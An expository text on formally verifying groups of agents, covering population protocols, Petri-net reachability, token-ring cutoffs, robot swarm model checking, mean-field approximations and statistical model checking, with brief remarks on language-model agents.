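Suppose a group of robots has to settle on the colour that most of them start with, and ties go to blue. Every robot starts as active red or active blue. Three rules are enough:

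- When an active red robot meets an active blue one, both become passive and keep their colours.
- When an active robot meets a passive robot of the other colour, the passive one takes the active one's colour.
- When two passive robots of different colours meet, both become blue.

The number of active reds minus the number of active blues never changes. If red starts with a majority, the active blues eventually run out and at least one active red remains. The third rule may still turn some passive robots blue, but with probability 1 there is eventually a run of meetings in which active reds turn all the blue robots red. After that nothing can change. A blue majority wins in a similar way. In a tie, all the robots become passive, and the third rule then turns them all blue.

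Without the third rule, the protocol still works for every odd number of robots, because they cannot tie. But two robots that start with different colours become passive and disagree for ever, so the protocol is not well specified. An engineer who tested only groups of 3, 5, 7 and 9 would miss the fault.

This protocol has four states and therefore only ten kinds of meeting, four of which change anything, so reading the whole table takes a minute. Proving that a table works for every group is much harder, and Esparza reports that the first design for a new task is hardly ever correct. He says the proof is difficult because the property is a liveness property, the meetings are random, and there are infinitely many starting configurations to cover. He first considered the problem in 2008 but could not solve it. In 2015, Esparza, Ganty and colleagues proved in *Verification of Population Protocols*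 that an algorithm can decide whether any given protocol is well specified.

The proof uses Petri nets, an older model of parallel processes. Because the robots are identical, a configuration is a list of how many are in each state. Three active reds, two active blues and no passive robots give $(3, 2, 0, 0)$. A meeting between an active red and an active blue changes this to $(2, 1, 1, 1)$. A Petri net also changes a list of counts by fixed amounts, but its steps may involve more than two participants and may create or remove them. The reachability problem is to decide whether a net can get from one given list of counts to another, matching every count exactly.

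An algorithm for Petri-net reachability can be used to decide whether a protocol is well specified. Esparza explains that the reverse also works, because a polynomial-time translation turns every reachability problem into a problem about a protocol. Checking protocols is therefore at least as hard as Petri-net reachability.

Mayr proved in 1981 that reachability is decidable, but its exact cost remained unknown for another forty years. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, found it, and so, independently, did Leroux (2021), in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive*. The answer involves a sequence of functions that grow faster and faster:

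$$F_1(n) = 2n, \qquad F_k(n) = \underbrace{F_{k-1}(F_{k-1}(\dots F_{k-1}}_{n \text{ times}}(1)\dots)).$$

This makes $F_2(n) = 2^n$, and $F_3(n)$ is an exponential tower of $n$ twos. $F_3(4)$ is 65,536, and $F_3(5)$ has 19,729 digits. The Ackermann function uses $n$ as both the level and the input, so $F_\omega(n) = F_n(n)$. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and its fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

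A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Every $F_k$ is primitive recursive, but the Ackermann function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. The worst-case time needed to decide reachability grows like the Ackermann function, so no algorithm for reachability or for checking population protocols can run within a primitive recursive time limit.

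A small example from Czerwiński and Orlikowski suggests how simple steps lead to such numbers. It starts with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Each round moves $x into $y$ one unit at a time, then moves $y$ back into $x$, adding two units for each one removed. A round can double $x$, so $n$ rounds can reach $2^n$. A net cannot check partway through that a loop has run to the end. But a reachability problem fixes the exact final counts, and the problem can be designed so that only runs that complete every loop end with those counts. The full proof combines parts that work this way to produce much faster growth.

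The computation required depends heavily on the number of counters. Leroux notes that it has a primitive recursive upper bound for each fixed number of counters, but he shows that with ten counters no tower of exponentials of fixed height is large enough to bound it.

Population protocols are close to the ideal case for local verification. The agents are identical and have few states, they affect one another only in pairs, and a complete table gives the result of every possible meeting. All of the difficulty in verifying their collective behaviour comes from how the meetings combine, which checking one meeting at a time does not cover.

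### Worst cases and ordinary systems

These theorems concern whole classes of systems, and their proofs rely on the members of each class that are hardest to verify, which are groups designed to compute by counting in binary or imitating a tape. Delivery robots that share a lift don't need to do either. The invariant for the lift key was enough to prove safety for any number of robots in a few lines, even though the general problem is undecidable. But the Game of Life shows that a system can be capable of computation without anyone having intended it, so a system that wasn't designed to compute may still be hard to verify.

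Experience with tools is more encouraging than the worst cases suggest. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017) defined a narrower class of protocols that can still compute everything that population protocols in general can compute. They also built the first software to prove automatically that a protocol is well specified for all starting configurations. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, Emerson and Namjoshi reported promising early experiments on a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general.

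An engineer's choice of how agents communicate also greatly affects how hard they are to verify. For anonymous agents that broadcast to everyone, the time needed to check safety grows faster than every primitive recursive function, as Esparza reports. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* (Esparza, Ganty and Majumdar, 2013) shows that the problem is only coNP-complete if the agents and one leader communicate solely through a shared register that nobody can lock. In that class, every fault has a short demonstration that a computer can check quickly, although finding it may take a long time.

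None of the results above depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem. Many finer lower bounds elsewhere in computer science did depend on it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, so those bounds no longer have that support.

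The theorems also do not show that pairs of agents are easy to verify. The comparison between 64 joint states and $10^{18}$ assumes that each agent has eight states. Esparza points out that, by Rice's theorem, every non-trivial question about the behaviour of a single program with unbounded variables is already undecidable. If agents can run arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, exact verification therefore fails in general even for one agent.

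Even a single language-model agent has too many possible inputs for any model checker to list, although its memory is limited. If a model reads up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ different full-length inputs. Dantas and colleagues found that no current approach to checking such agents' plans meets all their criteria, which include soundness (never passing an unsafe plan), completeness (recognising every safe plan), scalability and leaving the agent useful. To verify even a pair of language-model agents exactly, an engineer first has to replace each of them with a far simpler model, and the proof applies to the real agents only to the extent that the simpler models represent them accurately.

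## Verifying a group of any size from small groups

When forty delivery robots run the same code, swapping two of them usually changes nothing but the names. If robot 7 is waiting for the lift while robot 12 works, the possible futures are the same as if their roles were reversed. An ordinary model checker still examines both situations. Several exact methods exploit this redundancy, and for some systems they can prove a result for every larger group by checking only a handful of agents.

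### Counting agents instead of naming them

Counter abstraction replaces the list of what each agent is doing with the number of agents in each state. For $n$ agents with $k$ states each, the number of possible counts is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}.$$

If each of 100 agents can be in one of four states, the group has $4^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, joint states, but only 176,851 possible counts of how many agents are in each state. These counts are enough to check a property exactly, as long as the agents don't react to one another's identity and the property doesn't mention a particular agent. Mean-field models, by contrast, approximate a large population by the fraction of agents in each state.

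Forty robots that share a lift with one key can reach about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ joint states, but only 81 combinations of how many robots are waiting and how many are riding. In 41 of these, the key is on its hook and between 0 and 40 robots are waiting. In the other 40, one robot is riding and between 0 and 39 others are waiting. To check that no robot waits forever, the model tracks one robot separately and counts the other 39. Since the robots are identical, the result for that robot holds for all of them.

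These counts still assume a fixed number of robots. A coarser model covers every number at once by recording only whether each state is empty or occupied. With four states, there are 15 possibilities, since at least one state has to be occupied. The coarse model includes every run that a real group could produce, so any property that holds on all the model's runs also holds for groups of every size.

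The coarse model also includes runs that no real group could produce, so a failure in it may be a false alarm. When a robot leaves the lift and returns the key, the model has no record of whether that robot was alone, so it includes a run in which another robot is still riding. The next robot then takes the key and enters the lift, and the model checker reports a clash that the key invariant rules out.

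### Rings in which two to five agents are enough

A cutoff is a group size such that checking groups up to that size shows whether a property holds for all larger groups. In 1995 Emerson and Namjoshi found very small cutoffs for identical processes that pass a single token clockwise round a ring. *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem* (Namjoshi, 1998) gives the result in full. A process needs the token for some of its actions and must eventually pass it on. The token carries no information.

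The cutoff depends on how many processes the property mentions at a time:

| The property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| each process by itself | every process that asks for entry eventually gets it | 2 |
| each pair of neighbours | two neighbours never use a shared tool at once | 3 |
| any two processes | no two processes are ever in the critical section together | 4 |
| two neighbours and any other process | the processes take turns in ring order | 5 |

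The proof for any two processes runs as follows:

1. Rotating a ring of identical processes changes nothing, so it is enough to consider pairs that include process 0.
2. The rest of the ring consists of stretches of processes that the property doesn't mention. Whatever happens inside a stretch, the two observed processes notice only that the token goes in at one end and later comes out at the other. One process can do the same, so it can stand in for the whole stretch.
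3. The other observed process is either next to process 0 on one side, next to it on the other side, or separated from it on both sides. A ring of four contains all these cases.

This works only if the property cannot count steps, because a count would reveal how long a stretch is. Namjoshi's results therefore cover "this robot eventually rides" but not "this robot rides within ten steps".

In the lift example, whether two is a cutoff depends on the rule for passing the key. If a departing robot may hand the key to any waiting robot, two is not a cutoff, because a third robot can wait for ever. If the robots instead pass the key round a fixed circle and the theorem's conditions hold, checking a ring of two is enough to determine whether every waiting robot eventually rides, however many robots there are.

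The result may not hold if the system changes slightly. Namjoshi proved that the problem becomes undecidable once the token carries a single bit. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, extended the method to other layouts and found small cutoffs for stars and for networks in which every process is linked to every other. But they also proved that the problem is undecidable, and that cutoffs do not exist, if processes may choose which direction to send the token.

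### A swarm that works with two robots and fails with three

Robot swarms are a natural test for these methods, because robots can break down while the swarm is working. *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) studies a swarm that has to stay together using only short-range radio. Under its rules, called the Alpha algorithm, each robot drives forward and counts the robots within range. A count below a threshold, α, signals that the robot is leaving the swarm, so it turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it makes a random turn, which keeps the swarm from collapsing.

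Winfield and colleagues wrote each robot's rules as a temporal-logic formula and joined the formulas with "and" to describe the swarm. In the same notation, they wrote two properties they wanted the swarm to have. The first is that every robot has a neighbour again and again, and the second is that from some time on every robot has at least $k$ neighbours. The last step would be to prove that the swarm formula implies these properties, but they had only begun to experiment with this. They also noticed a gap in the specification, because a swarm that splits into separate groups of $k+1$ robots still satisfies the stronger property.

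In 2012, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* to check whether every robot that loses contact always regains it. They modelled two or three robots on a square grid whose edges wrap round, mostly between 5×5 and 8×8. When all the robots moved at the same time, the property held with two robots but failed with three on every grid tried.

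In one failing run, two robots drive north, one behind the other, while the third sets off south. It loses contact after one step, turns round and follows. But all the robots move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind for ever. The two leaders still have each other as neighbours, and no rule makes them wait. This known flaw of the algorithm arises whenever a single link joins a robot or group to the rest of the swarm. The algorithm still failed with three robots when Dixon and colleagues doubled the radio range or required two neighbours instead of one.

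Checking pairs of robots would miss this fault, because it occurs only when there is a third robot. Even the finding that two robots pass depends on a judgement about timing. When the robots moved one at a time, two of them could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues set those failures aside because real robots check their contacts several times per movement and so react almost simultaneously. That seems reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from observing robots, not from the model checker.

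On a 5×5 grid, each robot has 200 states (25 squares, four headings and two modes of motion), so two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. Some of the three-robot checks took several hours. Simulations of the algorithm typically use forty robots, which would have about $10^{92}$ joint states. Dixon and colleagues proved that suitable failing runs on one grid carry over to every larger grid, but this does not establish whether results carry over to larger numbers of robots.

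*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) addresses the number of robots. Its procedure first checks a coarse model of the kind described above, and a pass would have completed the verification. The Alpha algorithm failed this check, but the failure could have been a false alarm. The procedure therefore looks for a real swarm of $c$ robots that can reproduce every behaviour of a coarse model that tracks $c-1$ robots individually. If it finds one, $c$ is a cutoff.

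For the Alpha algorithm on a 5×5 grid with a range of one square, the cutoff is three. Finding it took about nine minutes, and checking the three-robot swarm took 15 seconds. The two results together show that the algorithm fails for every swarm of more than two robots. Checking larger swarms directly is much harder. The model of five robots had $2.76 \times 10^{34}$ states, and the tool ran out of time on seven robots.

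The method's search for a cutoff may never end, because some swarms have none. The method also leaves out collision avoidance, so robots in the model can drive through one another.

### Properties that appear only in large swarms

Some collective behaviours are meant to work only above a certain group size. Dixon and colleagues mention a related algorithm that makes a swarm drive towards a beacon and typically needs at least five robots. Requiring such behaviour in groups of every size would mean rejecting a good design.

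Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, therefore ask for less. Write $S(n)$ for the swarm with $n$ robots. The property $\varphi$ is emergent if there is a number $t$, the emergence threshold, such that

$$S(n) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \quad \text{for every } n \geq t.$$

Unlike Bedau's definition, this one does not depend on how hard the property is to derive. Even a property that holds for one robot and for every larger group counts as emergent. The definition is about whether a swarm behaves dependably once it is big enough, which is arguably what a buyer of robots wants to know.

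Their procedure has four steps:

1. Build a coarse model that tracks individually the few robots that the property mentions (say $m$ of them) and records only which states the others occupy.
2. Unfold this model into a tree of possible runs. Cut off a branch when a loop has repeated a set number of times, which depends on how deeply the property nests its statements about time. The remaining tree is finite.
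3. Count how many robots each branch would need if a real swarm were to act it out. Take the largest count and add $m$ to get $t$.
4. Model-check the swarm of exactly $t$ robots.

One check is enough because a larger swarm can do everything that a smaller one can. In the model, a robot perceives which actions occur nearby but not how many robots perform each one. An extra robot can therefore start in the same state as an existing one and copy its every move without changing how the other robots react. A swarm of $t$ robots is large enough to act out every branch of the tree, so adding more robots doesn't change whether the property holds. If the swarm of $t$ has the property, then $t$ is a threshold. If it doesn't, no larger swarm has the property either, so there is no threshold.

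The procedure always finishes with the right answer. This does not contradict Apt and Kozen's undecidability theorem, because the procedure covers only a restricted class of swarms. The threshold may not be the smallest possible, so the final check may be larger than necessary.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to the Beta algorithm, which the roboticist Julien Nembrini designed to fix the Alpha algorithm's flaw. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost one. If too few can, it turns back. Otherwise, it makes a random right-angle turn if it has gained neighbours and drives straight on if it has not. For robots with a range of one square on a 5×5 grid, Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually become permanently connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain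 of neighbours. They calculated a threshold of 16 and concluded that the property is not emergent.

The example is more useful for illustrating the procedure than for assessing the algorithm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left the software for future work and wrote only that a model checker "would return false" for the 16-robot swarm. Even if a robot's state were just its square and its heading, 16 robots would have $10^{32}$ joint states. The result is still plausible, because a single run that violates the property is enough to establish it. For example, if the robots can start anywhere, two groups might drive east in parallel, two rows apart, and no robot would ever gain or lose a neighbour.

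One of the settings is also odd. A robot turns back if the number of neighbours that can still detect the lost robot is less than a threshold, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio set this threshold to zero. Taken literally, this means that robots never turn back. Either the wording is imprecise or the test disabled the mechanism meant to fix the flaw.

### Swarms with chance and with small neural networks

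Engineers often want a probability instead of a yes or no, for example when radio contact is unreliable near the edge of its range. Lomuscio and Edoardo Pirovano extended the approach to swarms whose agents behave partly at random. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, they identified emergent properties that concern a limited number of steps and tried their method on an algorithm in which ant-like agents cover an area.

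In *A counter abstraction technique for verifying properties of probabilistic swarm systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2022) extend the probabilistic model checker PRISM with a more general method. They note that the general problem is undecidable here too, so their procedure does not settle every case. Their *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* gives a procedure for verifying properties about what agents can bring about by choosing their strategies. This procedure is complete for one specification language but only partial for another.

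*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) added neural networks to the agents. The agents live in a colony that needs a guard. Each starts with three health points and can have at most four. An agent loses two points for guarding and gains one for resting while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses three. Ordinary code applies these rules, but a neural network uses an agent's health to determine whether the agent is willing to guard. The network has two hidden layers of four neurons each and was trained by trial and error in games of four agents.

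Kouvaros and colleagues asked whether two agents can be alive after a given number of steps. In a colony of two, this is possible after two steps but not after three, four or five. In a colony of three, it is possible in all four cases, and the method proves that the same is true of every larger colony. For five steps, the two checks behind this result took about three minutes in total. Direct checks of six agents finished within the one-hour limit for up to three steps, but not for four or five.

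The guarantee is weak because it means only that survival is possible. Kouvaros and colleagues also asked whether the agents survive in *every* course of play, and found that this fails after a single step because willing guards may all choose to rest. They checked only fixed numbers of steps because the problem without a limit is undecidable for agents of this kind. Colony size is no longer the obstacle in this example, but the network is small, with eight hidden neurons and a single number as its input.

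### What the methods demand, and whether language models comply

Counting helps most when agents far outnumber their possible states. Three robots with 200 states each have 8 million joint states and 1,353,400 possible counts, so counting reduces the number by a factor of only about six. This factor cannot exceed $n!$, the number of ways to order $n$ agents. Recording only which states are occupied doesn't necessarily help. With 200 states there are $2^{200}$ possible sets, which equals the $4^{100}$ joint states that counting avoided for 100 agents with four states each.

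The requirement that agents be identical is easier to relax. De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso (2018), in *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems*, point out that a single shared program can in principle describe different robots by branching according to the robot's type. They consider this acceptable for mostly uniform swarms, but for groups of specialists it makes the description much more complex and verification harder. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their framework for emergent properties can handle several types of agent, as long as the number of types is finite.

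Copies of one language model meet this requirement fairly well. They run the same program, and their answers can vary randomly because the requirement allows identical agents to make different random choices from the same options. If the copies have different instructions, such as "planner" and "reviewer", the verification model needs one agent type for each role.

Copies of a model have many possible states, though, because a copy's state includes all the text in its context. After a few exchanges, hardly any two copies have read the same text, so the number of copies in any given state is almost always zero or one. For 100 copies, ignoring their order could reduce the number of cases by a factor of up to $100!$, or about $10^{158}$. That is negligible next to the roughly $10^{500{,}000}$ inputs that a single model might receive.

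Language models also communicate far too freely. A written message carries much more than one bit, often names its sender, and lets the recipient count how many others agree. In token-passing networks, a choice of direction is enough to eliminate cutoffs, and an agent that decides whom to write to has even more freedom.

An engineer can restore the missing conditions by placing each copy of the language model behind a small conventional program. In the hospital, this program could accept only two commands from the language model, "request the lift" and "leave the lift", and pass the key round a fixed ring by itself. The model checker would treat the language model as an unpredictable source of these two commands. A proof that no two robots ride together would then hold whatever the language model wrote, provided the program worked as modelled and the robots had no other way into the lift.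 A proof that every waiting robot eventually rides would also need either the assumption that each language model eventually gives the command to leave or a time limit that the program enforces.

This approach suits shared resources, permissions and turn-taking, where a short list of commands is enough. It is much less useful when agents must plan together or persuade one another, because the content of their messages then determines what the group does, and a model with two commands leaves that content out.

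## Approximating large groups by averages and by sampled runs

Counting the agents in each state, instead of tracking each agent separately, keeps a proof exact, but many groups have no cutoff and still have too many states to check this way. Two approximate methods can handle larger groups. A mean-field model replaces the individual agents with equations for the fraction of them in each state. Statistical model checking simulates the whole group many times and counts how often a property holds. Each method has a precise mathematical guarantee, but neither guarantees that every run has the property.

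### From a copying rule to an equation

Suppose $N$ delivery robots can pick up from one another the habit of checking a parcel's label before they set off. Two rules apply to every robot that has the habit:

- It meets a randomly chosen robot $\beta$ times an hour on average. If the other robot lacks the habit, it copies it.
- It loses the habit $\gamma$ times an hour on average, for example because it restarts.

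If $I$ robots have the habit, the chance that a randomly chosen robot lacks it is $(N-I)/N$. The number with the habit therefore rises by one at rate $\beta I(N-I)/N$ and falls by one at rate $\gamma I$. Let $x = I/N$ be the fraction with the habit. Each event changes $x$ by $1/N$, so the expected change in $x$ per hour is $\beta x(1-x) - \gamma x$. The mean-field model treats this expected change as the actual change:

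$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta x(1-x) - \gamma x.$$

Epidemiologists use the same rules for infections that leave no immunity. Brightwell, House and Luczak's *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013) traces the equation to Verhulst in 1838 and the random version to Feller in 1939.

The fraction stops changing at $x = 0$ and at $x = 1 - \gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it settles at two thirds from any starting point above zero. If 1% of the robots start with the habit, half of them have it after about 26 hours. With $\beta = 0.09$, a robot passes the habit on less than once on average before losing it, so the habit dies out.

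An engineer could not tell these cases apart by watching a single meeting, because the robots copy correctly in both. The outcome depends on how often they copy compared with how often they forget. Once the engineer has measured both rates, solving the equation takes no longer for a million robots than for ten.

### How close the average is

In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved that such equations become accurate in large groups. For any fixed length of time and tolerance, the probability that the real fraction ever strays from the solution by more than the tolerance during that time falls to zero as the group grows. The starting fractions must approach the one used in the equation, and the rates must vary smoothly enough with the fractions. *Mean-field analysis of load balancing principles in large scale systems* (Horváth and Mészáros, 2023) reports that Kurtz also showed that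 the typical random deviation is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

For the robots at their two-thirds level, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{3N}$, which is 5.8 percentage points for 100 robots and 0.58 for 10,000.

The theorem describes what happens as groups grow, so it does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate for a particular group of forty. Explicit error bounds exist, but Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, call them very loose and note that they depend on the length of time covered. Engineers usually judge accuracy by comparing the equation's results with simulations.

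The equation assumes that every robot is equally likely to meet every other. If robots on different floors rarely meet, the model needs a separate fraction for each floor.

A habit that starts with a single robot is another exception. In a large group with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, there is a probability of $\gamma/\beta$, or one third, that the habit dies out before it spreads, although the equation always predicts growth. This is consistent with Kurtz's result, because the fraction of robots that start with the habit shrinks to zero as the group grows.

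### Robots that need a partner

*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, 2004) describes how to derive such equations from a robot's control program. The modeller groups the robot's actions into a few states, draws an arrow for each possible change of state, and writes one equation per state, with a term for each arrow into or out of that state.

They applied it to experiments by Ijspeert and colleagues, in which two to six small robots searched an arena for four sticks standing in holes. One robot can pull a stick only halfway out, so it holds the stick there and waits for another robot to pull it out completely. If no helper arrives in time, it lets go and resumes its search. The designer has to decide how long a robot should wait.

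The simplest version of the model has robots let go at a constant rate $g$. Let $n$ be the fraction of robots that are searching and $\rho$ the number of robots per stick. If the experimenter replaces each stick as soon as the robots have pulled it out, then in suitable units of time

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = -n\,[1 - \rho(1-n)] + 0.35\,\rho\, n(1-n) + g(1-n).$$

The terms stand for searchers that find free sticks, waiting robots that a helper releases, and waiting robots that give up. The factor 0.35 comes from tests with two real robots, in which a robot was 35% as likely to grab a stick held by another robot as to grab a free one.

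The number of sticks pulled per hour is proportional to $n(1-n)$, so it is highest when half the robots are searching. Setting $n = 1/2$ and $dn/dt = 0$ gives the best rate of giving up:

$$g = 1 - \frac{1.35\,\rho}{2}.$$

This falls to zero when there are about 1.48 robots per stick. With four sticks, robots in a group of five should let go after a while, but those in a group of six should hold on until help comes. The experiments showed the same two regimes. Lerman and colleagues describe the match as qualitative for groups of two, four and six, and report that more detailed equations agreed numerically with simulations of as few as eight robots.

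Equations for averages suit agents whose next move depends only on their current state and perhaps on how long they have been in it. Adding an agent's memory to its state is possible but can vastly increase the number of states, which is a serious obstacle for language-model agents. The equations also give little insight into worst cases.

### Checking one agent against the average

Even when the fraction of robots with the habit is almost predictable, each robot still gains and loses it at random. Bortolussi and Hillston introduced fluid model checking, which verifies properties of a single agent in a large population. It models that agent in full detail and replaces all the others with the solution of the mean-field equation.

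This rests on another limit theorem. As the population grows, any fixed number of agents come to behave, over a fixed length of time, as if they were independent, with each responding to the rest only through the average. The model checker therefore needs to handle only the few states of one agent, although the rates at which the agent moves between them vary with time.

In the example, a robot without the habit picks it up at rate $\beta x(t)$. Once the share of robots with the habit has settled at two thirds, this rate is 0.2 per hour, so a new robot picks up the habit within ten hours with probability $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86%. If only 1% of the robots have the habit when the new one arrives, the probability is about 9%. The requirement "a new robot picks up the habit within ten hours with probability at least 80%" is false early on and true later, so the algorithm has to work out when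 each part of a requirement holds.

Bortolussi and Hillston tested the approximation on clients that send requests to servers, with two clients for every server. A client may wait, get a reply or give up and recover. With only 15 clients and servers in total, the approximate probabilities of finding a client in each state were already close to those from simulation.

The method covers only properties with a time limit, because the theorems behind it apply only to those. It also treats agents as independent, which may be wrong in a small group. If two new robots each have a 14% chance of still lacking the habit after ten hours, the method gives a chance of about 2% that both lack it. In a group of ten, both robots depend on the same few teachers, so the true figure may be higher.

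### Habits that the equation keeps for ever

With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the equation predicts that the share of robots with the habit will stay at two thirds forever. In any finite group, however, the habit eventually disappears with probability 1. There is always some chance that every robot with the habit will lose it before passing it on, and once no robot has it, no robot can copy it.

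How long it takes depends enormously on the size of the group. Clancy and Tjia (2017), in *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models*, give an exact formula for the mean time and a simpler one for large groups. Starting from the whole number of robots nearest to two thirds, these give:

| Robots | Mean time until no robot has the habit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 hours |
| 10 | 23 days |
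| 20 | 3 years |
| 40 | about 11,000 years |
| 100 | about $10^{15}$ years |

In large groups, each extra robot multiplies the time before the habit dies out by about 1.5. The prediction that the habit lasts for ever is therefore close enough for 100 robots, but seriously wrong for ten. It can also fail for larger groups if copying barely outpaces forgetting. With $\beta = 0.11$, the equation predicts that 9% of the robots will keep the habit, but a group of 1,000 loses it after roughly a year on average.

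This is consistent with Kurtz's theorem, which applies when the length of time is fixed and the group grows. When we ask whether a group of ten will ever lose the habit, we instead fix the group's size and let the time grow, which gives the opposite answer. Clancy and Tjia conclude that above the threshold, where $\beta$ exceeds $\gamma$, the equation is no use for estimating when the habit will disappear.

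The stick-pulling equation fails in a similar way. Suppose there are four robots and four sticks, and a robot holding a stick never lets go while it waits for help, so that $g = 0$. In the equation's steady state, 26% of the robots are searching and sticks are pulled out at a constant rate. But once each robot is holding a different stick, none is free to help and the work stops permanently. Lerman and colleagues estimate that a robot comes across any given stick at a rate of about 0.02 per second. At that rate, the robots reach this deadlock in a minute and a half on average. An exact model checker would find it immediately, since the number of waiting robots can only be zero, one, two, three or four.

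### Groups that settle on one side

Some equations have two stable outcomes. Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025), in *How many more is different?*, discuss a model of cockroaches choosing between two identical shelters, which other researchers fitted to experiments. A cockroach is less likely to leave a shelter that holds many others. If $u$ and $v$ are the numbers in the two shelters, the arrivals and departures balance when

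$$u = v \qquad \text{or} \qquad uv = k,$$

where $k$ measures how many companions it takes to keep a cockroach in place. If $k = 100$, for example, 25 cockroaches settle with 20 in one shelter and five in the other. The even split is also a balance point, but an unstable one, so any small difference grows.

Over many runs, each shelter holds 12.5 cockroaches on average, which is far from what happens in a typical run. Solving the equation from an exactly even start is also misleading, because that solution never leaves the even split. Horváth and Mészáros point out that when equations have several stable outcomes, the starting point determines which one the solution approaches, whereas a finite system spends very long periods near one of them. The theorem that extends Kurtz's result to the long run therefore requires a single stable outcome.

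Even then, a small group may behave quite differently from its equation. Ants offered two identical food sources often crowd onto one, then switch to the other. In a simple model, an ant changes source by itself at rate $s$, or when it meets and follows an ant from the other source. Meetings happen at rate $r$ per ant. Each source gains as many ants through meetings as it loses, on average, so meetings cancel out of the equation. If $x$ is the fraction of ants at one source, what remains is

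$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s(1 - 2x),$$

whose only stable outcome is an even split. Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, found that simulated colonies below a critical size did not settle there. Meetings still cause random swings, which are largest when the colony is evenly split. When all the ants are at one source, no ant can meet one from the other, so the colony stays until some ant changes by itself.

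Calvert and colleagues put the critical size at about $r/s + 1$. With $r = 1$ and $s = 0.02$, this is about 50 ants. Their formula for the long-run distribution implies that a colony of 20 has at least 16 ants at one source about 70% of the time and is evenly split less than 3% of the time. If the ants were robots and neither of two corridors were ever allowed to carry more than three quarters of the traffic, the equation would wrongly predict that 20 robots meet this requirement.

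### How many runs are enough

Statistical model checking would expose the ants' behaviour quickly because it examines individual runs. The engineer states a property that each run either has or lacks within a time limit, simulates the group many times with fresh random draws, and estimates the property's probability as the fraction of runs that have it.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of runs. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is the fraction observed in $m$ independent runs, then

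$$P(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

To be within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ of the true probability with 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. This requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 26{,}492.$$

The formula does not include the number of agents or states, so the method avoids state explosion. It works for any system that an engineer can run repeatedly, including a group of language-model agents with memory. The guarantee also holds for small groups, which Kurtz's theorem does not cover.

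Larger groups still need more computing time, because each run takes longer. If one run of a group of language-model agents lasts ten minutes, 26,492 runs take about six months on a single machine. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs. Bortolussi and Hillston (2015), in *Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models*, say that one advantage of fluid model checking is that it avoids this computation.

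An error of one percentage point is acceptable when the question is whether deliveries arrive on time in 90% or 95% of runs, but it is far too large for rare catastrophic failures. If a group fails catastrophically in one run out of 100,000, an engineer who samples 26,492 runs has a 77% chance of never seeing the failure. Once in service, at 10,000 runs a day, the group would fail every ten days on average.

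A set of runs without any failure supports a tighter bound than one percentage point. If the true probability of failure is $p$, the chance of no failure in $m$ runs is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this chance to 1% shows that 26,492 runs without failure rule out, with 99% confidence, any failure probability above about one in 5,750. Ruling out a probability above one in a million with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million such runs.

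The forty robots with the label-checking habit show how both methods can miss the same event. Once the habit has settled at two thirds of the robots, the chance that all of them lose it on a given day is about one in four million. Under the equation this can never happen, and 26,492 simulated days would almost certainly not include a case. The exact formula gives the answer here, but most systems have no such formula. Engineers can also make a rare event more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards, if they already know roughly how the event happens.

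### Financial markets

Electronic markets seem well suited to approximate methods because they bring together huge numbers of traders who mostly don't know one another. In *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) examine what it would take to verify such markets. Their position paper sets out a research programme, but it doesn't build a formal model of a market or prove any theorems about one.

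Its most useful contribution is to sort the properties that people want from a market by what they depend on:

- Core properties follow from the trading rules. For example, once the market has processed its orders, the highest price that any buyer offers must be below the lowest price that any seller asks.
- Strategic properties concern the tactics that the rules encourage, such as "sniping", in which a fast trader accepts an outdated offer before its owner can withdraw it.
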